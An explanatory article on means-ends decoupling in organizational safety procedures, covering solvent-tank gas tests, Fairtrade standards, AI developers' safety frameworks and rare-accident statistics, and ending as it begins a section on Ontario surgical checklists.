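# Means-ends decoupling in organizational risk and safety procedures

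## Rules that are ignored and rules that are followed without effect

In the sociology of organizations, decoupling is any lasting gap between an organization's formal commitments and what it does or achieves. Policy-practice decoupling, the older idea, occurs when an organization adopts a rule but does not carry it out, or does so only on paper. Means-ends decoupling occurs when an organization follows a rule as written but the rule has little or no effect on the outcome it targets.

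Ignoring a rule and following it without effect can lead to the same accidents, as an invented example shows. Workers at a chemical company sometimes climb into solvent tanks to clean them, and solvent vapor has overcome several of them. The company therefore adopts a rule that before anyone enters a tank, a supervisor must measure the air inside with a gas meter and sign a form giving the reading. In one version, the supervisors are busy and the meter is in an office across the yard, so they sign the forms without fetching it. The files look complete, but workers keep collapsing. In the other version, the supervisors take a true reading every time, but they hold the meter just inside the hatch at the top of the tank. The vapor is heavier than air and gathers at the bottom, where the workers stand, so the readings come back clean and workers keep collapsing at nearly the old rate.

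Supervisors who sign the form without measuring ignore the rule, which is policy-practice decoupling, while those who measure faithfully at the hatch follow it without effect, which is means-ends decoupling. An inspector who compared the signed forms with the readings stored in the meter would catch the missing measurements in an afternoon, but would find no fault with the supervisors who measured at the hatch.

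### Why organizations adopt rules they do not carry out

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) introduced the idea of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations*, where they sought to explain why formal structure (departments, written policies, job titles, procedures) had spread so widely. The standard explanation, derived from Max Weber, was that formal structure is the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. That explanation depends on people following the procedures, and field researchers kept finding that they often did not.

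Meyer and Rowan argued that formal structure brings an organization legitimacy as well as coordination. Courts, funders, regulators, customers and the organization's own staff trust it more when it has the parts an organization is supposed to have. They called the shared beliefs about those parts "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking what the structures achieve, not that the beliefs are false. Safety rules are among their examples. A company needs No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces them, to avoid a charge of negligence or, in the extreme case, closure by the state. Similarly, econometric analyses reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and if a plan fails, the manager can produce them as evidence of prudence.

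An organization that depends on legitimacy in this way has trouble in its daily work, because general rules fit particular jobs badly and rules from different sources contradict each other. Meyer and Rowan consider four ways out and find a drawback in each. The organization could refuse the rules and lose the support that comes with them. It could conform rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, who would soon lose patience with the results. It could admit that its structure does not match its work, which would undermine its legitimacy. Or it could promise reform, which concedes that the present structure is inadequate. Such organizations instead keep the formal structure in place and let the work vary with practical needs.

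Keeping the two apart takes some effort. Managers hand tasks to professionals and do not look closely at what they do. They state goals vaguely or in terms of activity, as in hospitals that "treat, not cure, patients". They avoid gathering data on results, or keep the data out of sight, and they turn inspection into a ceremony. Accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because a settled relationship is easier to maintain than real control. This need not involve bad faith. Meyer and Rowan think that staff often work hard behind the facade to make things come out well, and they decline to judge whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall. But the missing data on results matter for both kinds of failure. A hospital that ignores its cure rates cannot find out whether a treatment works, even when its doctors perform it exactly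 as prescribed.

Stock buybacks are an unusually clear real case of decoupling, since a company either buys shares or does not. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations came under pressure to show that they kept their managers in check, and many adopted buyback programs. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed these programs over six years. Some firms carried them out, while others left them largely symbolic, which was more likely where top executives had power over their boards.

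Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, review four decades of research and identify further conditions that affect whether organizations follow the rules they adopt. Organizations are more likely to ignore a rule they have adopted when they face strong coercion, distrust whoever applies the pressure, or doubt that the practice works. Late adopters do this more than early ones. Organizations do it less when someone who matters to them is watching. Companies with close ties to government, for example, are less likely to do it if those ties let officials monitor them. In a survey of 302 senior financial executives, those under strong pressure from customers, suppliers or shareholders were more likely to use the company's ethics code in strategic decisions.

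The gap between policy and practice can also close without enforcement, when staff take a symbolic rule seriously. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a 1992 study by Edelman of American organizations that responded to equal employment law by creating offices and positions meant largely for show. The people who filled those positions tried to do the job, and in time their work changed what the organizations did. Even when a rule is followed, it may not achieve its purpose.

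### The gap between means and ends

Meyer and Rowan briefly mentioned rules that are followed without effect. Their list of the ways formal structure becomes disconnected from work includes decisions that, "if implemented have uncertain consequences". Later research concentrated on decisions that organizations never implemented. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this emphasis led researchers to overlook a gap between means and ends that is "more prevalent and consequential" than the gap between policy and practice.

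Their reason is historical. The 1977 account depends on outsiders not looking very hard. Since then, the management sciences have spread, and demands for accountability and transparency have grown and extended to more subjects, from the protection of nature to employee morale. This scrutiny makes it harder for an organization to keep a rule only on paper, so the organization follows it. But checking that a rule is followed does not establish that following it does any good.

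The two kinds of decoupling occur under different conditions. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a 2022 review of sixty articles, associates policy-practice decoupling with a lack of monitoring, evaluation and sanctions. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, trace it to a lack of will or a lack of capacity. The remedy depends on which is missing, since giving a gas meter to a supervisor who has none helps more than a reprimand. Means-ends decoupling occurs in opaque fields when organizations implement a rule in earnest, often at considerable expense and under clear inducements to comply. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, gives the fullest definition of opacity, which is that observers have difficulty seeing what organizations do, establishing what causes what, and measuring the results.

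These conditions imply that more monitoring and stricter enforcement should narrow the gap between policy and practice but leave the gap between means and ends roughly unchanged. Enforcers check whether people follow a rule, so enforcement doesn't fix a rule that fails to achieve its purpose even when people follow it.

The evidence for the two parts of this prediction is uneven. The studies of monitored companies and of executives under pressure support the claim that scrutiny improves compliance. The claim that means-ends gaps survive scrutiny rests on a newer and smaller body of work. Boxenbaum and Jonsson still described this work as a new avenue of theorizing in 2017, and about half of the sixty articles in the 2022 review are classified under policy-practice decoupling, compared with only about a quarter under means-ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell based their statement that means-ends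 gaps are now the more common kind on a reading of existing research, not on a count of cases.

Writers on the subject also disagree about what "ends" means. Bromley and colleagues usually mean the organization's core goals, and their examples of decoupled practices include recycling, employee diversity efforts and charitable contributions. A law firm's recycling scheme may well reduce waste but contribute nothing to the practice of law. Wijen means the goals the rule was made to achieve. Wijen's sense is the useful one for safety procedures, because the tank rule should be judged by whether it prevents poisonings, regardless of its effect on solvent sales.

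Means-ends decoupling can occur whether or not the organization knows that its rule is a poor one. Boxenbaum and Jonsson give the example of a university that sets up a full system for monitoring the quality of its teaching and research, aware that the system measures quality badly. The supervisors at the hatch, by contrast, believe their readings, but the vapor is just as dangerous as it would be if they didn't.

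*Lost in Translation*, by Voxted, Kappel and Hasle, uses the term "means-ends decoupling" more loosely, for rules that an organization implements in a weakened form. It draws on 88 interviews about workplace health and safety in four large Greenlandic companies. Top executives declared safety a high priority but did not follow it up as strictly as economic performance. Local managers and workers, unsure what the policy required of them, carried out superficial activities that produced no relevant results. *Lost in Translation* locates policy-practice decoupling mainly at the top of these companies and means-ends decoupling at the workplace. The finding that both can occur in one company at the same time is valuable. But carrying out an activity superficially is first of all a failure to implement it, and under the strict definitions it counts as policy-practice decoupling unless the full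 version would also have failed.

*Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014), a commentary on Wijen's paper, asks whether the concept is drifting away from the theory that produced it. The question is fair for the tanks, where the problem is the position of a meter, which can be moved without any help from sociology. Institutional theory is more helpful in explaining why the meter stays where it is for years. A company that has satisfied its inspectors is under little pressure to ask whether the readings mean anything.

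Bromley and Powell foresee three consequences for organizations that monitor and evaluate activities whose results are hard to see. Their internal structures grow more complex, they are perpetually reforming, and they often divert resources from their core goals. Bromley and colleagues illustrate the growing complexity with an example from Michael Power's work on auditing, in which organizations set up audit committees, internal auditors and audit officers to manage the external audit, while the rest of the organization carries on much as before. Reform is perpetual because, when nobody can show whether a measure works, there is always a case for replacing it.

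Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofit organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. About half of the 200 had annual budgets below $200,000, so the hours spent on a plan are significant. Funders often made a plan a condition of support. The researchers consider it unclear whether the wider turn to business methods, which includes these plans, has reduced the social problems that the nonprofits exist to address.

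### Fidelity and efficacy

Two quantities make the distinction easier to apply. Fidelity is the share of cases in which people carry out a procedure as written. Efficacy is how much the procedure reduces the targeted harm when they do. As a first approximation,

total harm reduction = fidelity × efficacy.

Suppose an industry's tanks would cause 1,000 poisonings a year without any rule. Supervisors perform a test at 10% of tank entries, and it cuts poisonings there by 40%. About 100 poisonings would have happened during those entries, and the test prevents 40 of them. Suppose instead that supervisors perform a different test at every entry, and it cuts poisonings by 4%. This also prevents 40. The industry records 960 poisonings in both cases.

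| | Good test, rarely performed | Poor test, always performed |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 10% | 100% |
| Efficacy | 40% | 4% |
| Poisonings prevented per year | 40 | 40 |
| Prevented if enforcement raises fidelity to 100% | 400 | 40 |
| Prevented if a redesign raises efficacy to 80% and fidelity stays the same | 80 | 800 |

The two tests need different remedies. Training, monitoring and sanctions could multiply the benefit of the good test by ten, but would add nothing to that of the poor one, which supervisors already perform every time. The company should redesign the poor test, or drop it and spend the money on ventilation. The accident figures can't show which remedy is needed, because they are identical for both tests. Someone has to check directly whether supervisors perform the test as prescribed, for instance by watching a sample of entries, and then compare what happens with and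 without the test.

Real procedures will rarely be at either extreme. Fidelity of 50% and efficacy of 8% also yield 4%, and perfect enforcement would double that benefit, but only to 8%. Which kind of decoupling better describes such a procedure is a matter of degree and depends on which factor leaves more room for improvement.

The formula holds only under simplifying assumptions, and some of them fail in practice.

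- The cases in which people follow the procedure carry their proportionate share of the harm. If supervisors mostly test tanks that hold little solvent, 10% of entries might account for only 2% of poisonings, and a test with 40% efficacy would prevent 8 poisonings instead of 40.
- People either carry out the procedure or they do not. A supervisor who lowers the meter halfway has done something in between, and half a procedure may give half the benefit or none.
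- The procedure has no effect on cases in which people skip it. Regular testing might make workers more careful around every tank, or make them careless around the untested ones.
- Fidelity and efficacy do not influence each other, so that enforcing a rule harder leaves its usefulness unchanged, which Wijen disputes for opaque fields.

A rule's efficacy is also hard to estimate from outcomes when the outcomes are rare. If there were 1,000 poisonings a year, an analyst with enough years of data could detect a 4% reduction, but nobody could detect it if there were one poisoning every ten years. Evidence about efficacy would then have to come from earlier in the chain of events that leads to a poisoning.

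### Immediate and final aims

Most safety procedures work by way of an intermediate step. The immediate aim of the tank test is to detect dangerous vapor, and its final aim is to prevent poisonings. Between the two, somebody has to act on the reading, and the action has to work. For a procedure of this type efficacy is itself a product:

efficacy = chance of detecting the danger × chance that someone acts on the detection × chance that the action prevents the harm.

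Suppose the company corrects its mistake and has supervisors lower the meter to the floor of the tank. The test now finds the vapor in 80% of the tanks that contain it. Managers delay the work in half of those cases, and the tank airs out enough during the delay to prevent a poisoning one time in ten. Efficacy is again 4% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1), though an engineer who evaluated the test by its detection rate would call it a success.

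A procedure can also serve its final aim while doing badly on its immediate one. Supervisors who know they must take a reading might air the tank beforehand, so the meter rarely detects a hazard and fewer workers collapse. A low detection rate therefore does not show whether the procedure works, but it is a reason to look further.

At the middle step, managers may see a bad reading and send the workers in anyway. Whether this is a failure of fidelity or means-ends decoupling depends on the wording of the rule. If the rule forbids entry above a certain reading, the managers have broken it and the failure is one of fidelity. The rule in the invented example required only a measurement and a signed form, so a manager could record a lethal concentration, open the hatch and still comply. That is means-ends decoupling, even though a manager made the fatal decision.

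### The parts of an AI developer's safety framework

Companies that develop advanced AI models have adopted procedures with the same basic structure of test, judgment and response. They set these out in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer tests its models for severe risks and what it must do depending on the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Developers revise their frameworks, and the details below describe the versions in force at that date.

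A framework usually starts from a threat model, a plausible path by which a model's abilities could lead to catastrophe. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain such thresholds. One of Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

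OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model is "Critical" if it could open up a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release.

The developer then tests its models to find out whether they have reached a threshold. Typical frameworks call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. An evaluation gate is a point in this schedule that a model may not pass until the developer has run specified tests and judged the results. As with the gas meter, a clean result may mean that there is no danger or that the tester looked in the wrong place. A clumsy test may fail to bring out an ability that the model has. In seven of the twelve frameworks,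 the developer undertakes to draw out a model's full capabilities so that the tests do not underestimate them.

After the tests, named people within the company review the risks by reading the results and advising on or deciding a release. OpenAI has a standing body for this, the Safety Advisory Group, which also reviews and approves the company's threat models. If the reviewers conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, the framework requires safeguards. Some limit what users can get the model to do. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's restrictions. Nine frameworks state conditions for holding back a deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. When a developer releases a model, it commonly publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and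 safeguards.

METR compared nine elements of the twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve companies describe safeguards on deployment, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the framework. The least common element is a commitment to draw out full capabilities, even though the tests depend on it more than on any other element to detect anything.

A safety framework's fidelity is the share of occasions on which the developer runs the tests, holds the review and applies the safeguards as its own document prescribes. Its efficacy is how much those steps reduce severe harm when the developer takes them. The final aim of the procedure is to prevent a catastrophe, but catastrophes of the kind in the threat models are far too rare to yield an annual count like the 960 poisonings. Most of the available evidence on efficacy therefore concerns whether the tests achieve their immediate aim of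 detecting the dangerous abilities a model has.

It is easier to write a law that makes developers follow their safety procedures than one that makes the procedures work. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Both texts let developers set these thresholds and tiers themselves.

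## Why enforcing a rule can move it further from its goal

A lawmaker who didn't want AI developers to set their own thresholds could write thresholds into the statute, prescribe the tests and fine anyone who departed from them. Compliance would probably rise. But Wijen gives reasons to think that such strict enforcement can also make a rule less effective at achieving its goal, even as people follow it more closely. The argument concerns voluntary sustainability standards, the schemes behind labels such as Fairtrade on chocolate and the Marine Stewardship Council's mark on fish. Wijen expects it to hold in other opaque fields too, including health care and financial stability.

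### How opacity leads to uniform rules

Nobody can tell from a bar of chocolate whether children harvested the cocoa, and the organization that runs the label has similar trouble telling what happens on the farms. Wijen traces this problem to three features of the field. The first is causal complexity, which means that many factors affect the outcome and each other, so a farmer who wants to comply may overlook an important one. The second is practice multiplicity. Producers do the same job in many different ways, so a farmer who looks to the neighbors for guidance may copy the wrong practice. The third is behavioral invisibility. Outsiders can't see what producers do, often because the farms are remote, so a farmer who doesn't want to comply can pretend to.

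Standard setters respond with detailed, uniform rules because a phrase like "promoting social equity" is too vague for a farmer to act on or an auditor to check. They offer rewards, such as higher prices or access to certain buyers, and send auditors who can take the label away. The rewards make audits more necessary because a valuable label attracts producers who want it without the expense of earning it. They also teach a single set of best practices, which helps farmers who don't know how to comply and makes auditing easier.

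All of this increases compliance with the rules. But the complexity and variety that made the rules necessary also make a uniform rule likely to be wrong somewhere. Where many causes interact, a rule that solves one problem can create another, which Wijen calls a "waterbed effect". A practice that suits one place will not suit another where conditions differ. Conditions also change over time. Fixed fishing quotas can become counterproductive when the fish migrate. Similarly, the capital stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac grew out of date because its model was not updated as the mortgage market changed. Finally, there are often several ways to reach a goal, and a producer who finds a better one than the prescribed practice may not be allowed to use it.

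This could happen with the solvent tanks. Suppose the company wants to stop forms from being signed without a measurement, so it orders supervisors to photograph the meter half a meter inside the hatch and pays a bonus to those who send in the photograph. An auditor can now check every entry from a desk. But some supervisors had been lowering the meter on a rope because they had noticed that the vapor collects at the bottom. They stop doing this because a photograph of the rope wouldn't earn them the bonus.

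Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the order supervisors measured at 60% of entries, each in the way they thought best, and prevented 30% of the poisonings that would have happened there. Out of 1,000 poisonings that would otherwise have happened each year, they prevented 180 (0.6 × 0.3 × 1,000). After the order they measure at every entry, but efficacy drops to 10%, so they prevent only 100. Perfect compliance has led to 80 more poisonings a year. If efficacy had dropped only to 20%, they would have prevented 200. The order reduces poisonings only if efficacy stays above 18%.

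Wijen's argument is theoretical and concerns the direction of the effect, so it includes no such figures. Whether enforcement does more harm than good in a particular case depends on how much less effective people become when they give up their own judgment. Where every case is alike, they may lose nothing. If the vapor always sinks, a uniform order to measure at the floor of the tank is better than letting each supervisor decide. Wijen accepts a limit of this sort and expects little conflict between compliance and achievement in transparent fields such as athletics, where strict anti-doping tests need not interfere with fair play.

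### Fairtrade's ban on child labor

Wijen's main example is Fairtrade's ban on child labor, which is meant to protect children from exploitation. In 2012 the Forum of African Investigative Reporters published a critical investigation of Fairtrade chocolate. Many small farmers told the reporters that enforcing the ban risked lowering the family's income, and with it the children's chances of going to school. A Cameroonian farmer described the work as household chores that children do to help their parents. Wijen concludes that the ban may be practical only for producers with middling incomes, who can afford to do without their children's work.

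The same investigation criticized Fairtrade's requirement that small farmers organize into cooperatives. The requirement was meant to strengthen their bargaining position and share income more equally, but the reporters found that it worsened exploitation by the established cocoa bosses.

This evidence is thin because it consists of farmers' worries and reporters' judgments, and nobody measured incomes or school attendance with and without the ban. Whether the ban failed also depends on the goal. If it keeps children out of the fields, it has achieved its immediate aim, even if the families end up poorer. Wijen judges it against Fairtrade's wider mission, which includes fighting poverty. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), by Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, cites a clearer failure, Nestlé's system for finding and remedying child labor in its cocoa supply chain. The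 company made a substantial effort, including local training, but years later the system had not substantially reduced child labor on the farms.

Research on whether sustainability standards work is inconclusive. Wijen cites studies that found benefits, one that found only modest benefits, and others that found either no correlation with better performance or a negative one. The results could be mixed because rigid rules help in some places and hurt in others. They could also be mixed because some standards are better than others, or because poor performers are especially keen to get a label.

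### A trade-off between remedies

Wijen argues that measures which close the gap between policy and practice tend to widen the gap between means and ends, and vice versa. Strict enforcement gets supervisors to take the reading at the hatch, but it also keeps the meter there. Letting them decide how to measure allows the good ones to find the vapor and the lazy ones to stay in the office. Wijen specifies in a footnote that the trade-off is between the remedies, not between the gaps themselves. If the gaps traded off, the fact that people ignored a rule would be evidence that the rule was good. Both gaps can be wide at once, as when a company requires a reading at the hatch, where it is useless, and its supervisors don't take it.

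Wijen proposes three ways to soften the conflict.

- **Think through the side effects before fixing the rule.** Standard setters can map what affects what in a region and run simulations or scenarios. These might show that in a very poor area, limits on children's hours and tasks, together with an employer's duty to provide schooling, would do more good than a total ban.
- **Get adopters to share the goal.** Standard setters can screen applicants, train them in what the standard is for and bring them together to learn from each other, as some schemes do through farmers' clubs. People who want the result need fewer rules and can have more freedom. Wijen thinks it would be naive to expect this to convert those who joined purely for the money.
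- **Combine a common core with local variants.** All adopters follow a few basic principles, and groups in similar conditions get versions of the standard that suit them. A small fishery with little data, for example, needs a different standard from a large one with plenty.

The opacity that caused the problem also limits these proposals. A useful simulation requires its designer to know what causes what, and that knowledge is missing in an opaque field. An auditor cannot easily tell a producer who shares the goal from one who has learned to talk that way. Local variants give producers a reason to argue that they belong under the most lenient one. Of the three proposals, local variants have the best practical support. Conservation International and Starbucks based a coffee standard on field experiments in the countries concerned, and found farming practices that a standard imposed from above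 would have missed. Wijen does not expect any of the proposals to remove the conflict, and argues that rules in highly opaque fields can never fully achieve their goals.

### Whether an ineffective rule is a case of decoupling

Haack and Schoeneborn object to using the word "decoupling" for rules that people follow without effect. An organization that keeps a policy only for legitimacy risks punishment once outsiders check, whereas one that follows a useless rule has chosen an unsuitable tool. Fixing a useless rule takes better design and cost-benefit calculation, and has little to do with outsiders' approval. Haack and Schoeneborn fear that using one term for both problems will make the idea of decoupling harder to develop and test.

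Haack and Schoeneborn also think the two ideas rest on incompatible assumptions. Saying that means are decoupled from ends requires treating the ends as fixed. In the tradition they want to preserve, people construct their goals together and keep revising them, and often discover a goal only after noticing that they have the means to reach it. Ends are therefore "moving targets", and a gap that a researcher measures between means and ends may soon change.

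They therefore criticize the trade-off as too static. When critics expose or merely suspect a gap between a company's promises and its conduct, managers often respond with more promises. Because these promises are public, others can hold the managers to them, and the managers become "morally entrapped". Over time the company works out what the promises require, revises its goals in discussion with its critics, and changes what it does. On this account, an unfulfilled policy can be an early stage of a real one. A regulator who punished every gap between promises and conduct might then discourage promises that would have led to changes in conduct.

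Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, replied that Meyer and Rowan had already pointed to the gap between means and ends when they wrote that institutional rules work as myths depicting formal structures as rational means to desirable ends. Wijen also considered it "no less than outrageous" to suggest that institutional scholars should study the failures of symbolic adoption and leave the solutions to others. Wijen agreed that symbolic adoption can turn into real implementation over time and that the parties' views can partly converge. But in an opaque field, a rule can be interpreted in too many ways for everyone to settle on the same one. The parties may also have interests that discussion can't reconcile. For example, a company that joined a standard to gain access to a market still has a reason to avoid the costly pollution controls it requires,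 even after years of meetings.

The passage that Wijen quotes from Meyer and Rowan is weaker support than it looks, because it says that people believe formal structures serve desirable ends, and the structures could in fact serve them well. Meyer and Rowan's remark about decisions with uncertain consequences even "if implemented" is more relevant. But if strict enforcement makes a rule less useful, the trade-off exists whether sociologists call the result decoupling or bad engineering. Enforcement is strict because outsiders want proof of compliance, which is still a matter of legitimacy.

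The point about moving targets applies less to safety procedures than to corporate responsibility in general. People may dispute what a fair price for cocoa is, but a company and its workers are unlikely to change their view that workers should not collapse. The intermediate aim, however, can shift. A company that finds poisonings hard to count may start to treat the number of readings as its goal, and by that measure the rule at the hatch is a complete success. An ineffective rule can therefore escape notice when the goal shifts to fit the available means.

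Public promises are a good reason not to dismiss policies that exist only on paper, and Edelman's study of equal employment offices also suggests this. Such promises help less when the rule itself doesn't work. If a company promised to take readings at the hatch, critics can shame it into taking them there, even if the hatch is the wrong place to measure. Public discussion can improve the rule only if somebody finds out that it is failing and says so.

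### Why organizations keep rules that do not work

Studies of a police service and of clothing shops suggest why people may keep following an ineffective rule even though it takes time and money. Researchers used to expect such rules to be unstable because the people paying for them should eventually notice that they get nothing in return.

In *From Rational Myth to Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*, Dick (2015) studied part-time work in the British police. The policy's official purpose was to retain the skills and experience of officers, mainly women, who might otherwise have left. Units that took part-time officers saw few benefits, and the arrangement interfered with their operational goals. This is means-ends decoupling in Bromley and Powell's sense, though the policy may have done better at keeping officers in the service.

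Dick explains the policy's survival by separating its stated function from an unstated one. In practice, the policy made managers answerable for how they handled requests for part-time work, so they were unwilling to refuse. The stated purpose made the resulting inefficiency easier to tolerate, a process Dick calls "institutional satisficing" (to satisfice is to settle for what is good enough). Occasionally the policy served its stated purpose by accident. Managers cited the need to keep skilled officers to justify controversial ways of fitting part-timers into frontline roles, and some of these arrangements used the officers' skills.

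A useless safety check could stay in place for a similar reason, since a manager who drops it will have to explain the decision if an accident follows.

In the Swedish case, fashion retailers collected used garments from their customers. Stål and Corvellec (2022), in *Organizing Means–Ends Decoupling*, found that the retailers kept this work separate from their core business, both organizationally and in time. According to Athanasopoulou and colleagues, the organizational separation made managers less likely to notice the gap between means and ends, and the separation in time made the gap seem legitimate, presumably because a manager can always think that a scheme whose benefits lie in the future has not failed yet. Stål and Corvellec's earlier paper, *A decoupling perspective on circular business model implementation*, describes how seven Swedish clothing companies used outsourcing and internal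 separation to protect their usual business model from demands that they reuse materials, and also tried to influence those demands.

The police managers knew what problems part-time work caused in their units and had reasons to accept them. The retailers arranged matters so that fewer people had to confront such problems. Better information might therefore help a retailer, but it would not have helped a police manager who already had it and was afraid to say no.

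### How some companies narrow the gap

Athanasopoulou and colleagues looked for companies that had avoided the problem. They compared four multinationals, which they called SouthMining, NorthMining, WaterCo and TobaCo, using 81 interviews with managers and outside advisers, along with 70 reports, articles and web pages. They identified 13 social and environmental initiatives that the companies had carried out, and judged whether each had achieved its aim based on the views of managers and of the people it was supposed to help. In the three cases where these groups disagreed, the researchers accepted the view of the intended beneficiaries.

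| Company | Initiatives assessed | Achieved their aim |
|---|---|---|
| SouthMining | 4 | 3 |
| WaterCo | 3 | 2 |
| NorthMining | 3 | 1 |
| TobaCo | 3 | 0 |

Managers in all four companies most often named regulation as the outside pressure that shaped their efforts, so the type of pressure does not obviously explain the difference. SouthMining and WaterCo differed in taking an approach that the researchers call experimental. Local managers found out what was happening around their own sites, adapted the program to local conditions, and learned from the results. NorthMining and TobaCo aimed for consistency, so senior managers set company-wide standards, collected information centrally, and checked that the sites complied.

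Faithful compliance can end very badly, as it did at NorthMining. The company wanted a mine in a developing country to benefit the people living nearby, and formed a partnership with the local authorities, but they were corrupt and most of the money left the region. Local people occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died. The company's head of legal affairs told the researchers, "We obeyed all the laws, we paid all the taxes". SouthMining, by contrast, consulted the local community about its HIV program and adjusted it in response. Within three years, more than three-quarters of its HIV-positive employees had registered, and nearly half of those had begun treatment.

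Managers' attitudes also differed. At SouthMining and WaterCo, 12 of 45 interviewees volunteered that social responsibility increases profits, while none of the 36 at the other two companies did. Those 36 more often described it as a way to reduce risks to the company, such as damage to its reputation. The researchers argue that managers who assume social responsibility will eventually be profitable are free to ask whether a program works, while those who must keep proving its value to shareholders and the media collect information for that purpose instead. They conclude that incentives and monitoring may get a policy carried out, but that its results depend more on shared values and on employees who can make their own decisions. A 2020 study by Dick and Coule, which they cite, similarly found that charities were more likely to achieve their aims when they could justify not complying with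 respectable but dysfunctional practices.

Of the 13 initiatives, the six that succeeded had involved local learning or adaptation and the seven that failed had not, wherever there was enough evidence to tell. This pattern calls for some caution because the same researchers rated the outcomes and worked out the explanation, using the same interviews and documents. They may have found it easier to see learning in a program that had gone well. Four companies are also too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause, as the researchers acknowledge.

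Only one of the 13 initiatives was a workplace safety procedure, and it failed. SouthMining, otherwise the most successful of the four companies, set up a whistleblowing program to make its mines safer. Managers thought it worked, but the evidence from the workers' side was negative. The researchers also acknowledge that applying safety measures uniformly across a company can reduce pollution accidents. Their argument for experimentation is strongest when a company wants to do more than limit the damage it does.

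Experimentation also makes a company harder to supervise from outside. An auditor can see whether every site follows the same standard, but has much more trouble judging whether a local manager was wise to depart from it. Athanasopoulou and colleagues suggest asking who gathers the information, who has the authority to change a practice, and what the company has learned from its failures. These are reasonable questions, but a company could prepare good answers as easily as a file of signed forms.

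### How rare accidents hide an ineffective procedure

SouthMining could learn from its results because it could count the employees who registered for treatment. A company that guards against a rare disaster may go for years without anything to count, which is a bigger obstacle to learning than most people would guess. All the accident rates below are invented.

Suppose a company puts each of its products through a safety review before release. It has made 30 releases, and none has caused a serious accident. If every release carries the same risk *p* and the releases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that the record does not rule out at the usual 95% level:

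(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 9.5%.

The company's perfect record is therefore compatible with any accident risk up to about 9.5% per release. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of releases, so the company would need about 600 releases without an accident to bring it down to 0.5%.

| True risk of an accident per release | Chance of no accident in 30 releases |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 93% |
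| 0.5% | 86% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 9.5% | 5% |

The managers can learn just as little from the record about whether the review works. Suppose the risk without any review would be 0.5% per release, and the managers think it equally likely that the review halves this risk or does nothing. The chance of 30 clean releases is 93% if the review halves the risk and 86% if it does nothing. After 30 clean releases, the managers should raise their confidence that the review works from 50% to 52% (0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.86)). In practice, their confidence is likely to rise much more.

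A direct comparison would be more informative, but it needs a great many releases. Imagine that one group of releases goes through the review and another does not, and that the review really does cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.25%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed in each group:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.0025 × 0.9975) ÷ (0.005 − 0.0025)² ≈ 9,400.

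The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 9,400 releases in each group, the analyst would expect about 47 accidents without the review and between 23 and 24 with it. An industry that made 100 releases a year would need 188 years to complete the comparison, even for a procedure that prevents half of all accidents. For a procedure with an efficacy of 4%, like the poor tank test, each group would need about 1.9 million releases.

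Conditions are usually less favorable in practice than in these calculations. Products change, so the record of the first ten releases may be a poor guide to the risk of the thirtieth. People discover some accidents late, or never connect them with the release that caused them. A company would also rarely agree to skip the review for half its products to find out whether it works.

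## Surgical safety checklists in Ontario

In a typical three-month period, more than 700 surgical patients in Ontario die in hospital or within 30 days of surgery, so researchers don't need very long records to find out whether a safety procedure saves lives. When the province's hospitals adopted a surgical safety checklist, researchers compared outcomes across more than 200,000 operations and found little change, although the hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time.

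### The checklist and the 2009 study

The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points. Before anesthesia, they confirm the patient's identity, the procedure and the site, check that the pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood) is working, and review allergies, airway problems and likely blood loss. Before the first incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon, anesthetist and nurses raise any concerns, and the team confirms that any necessary antibiotics were given within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that the count of needles, sponges and instruments is complete, and the team discusses the patient's recovery. Some items verify a physical step, while others are meant to prompt the team to talk to each other.

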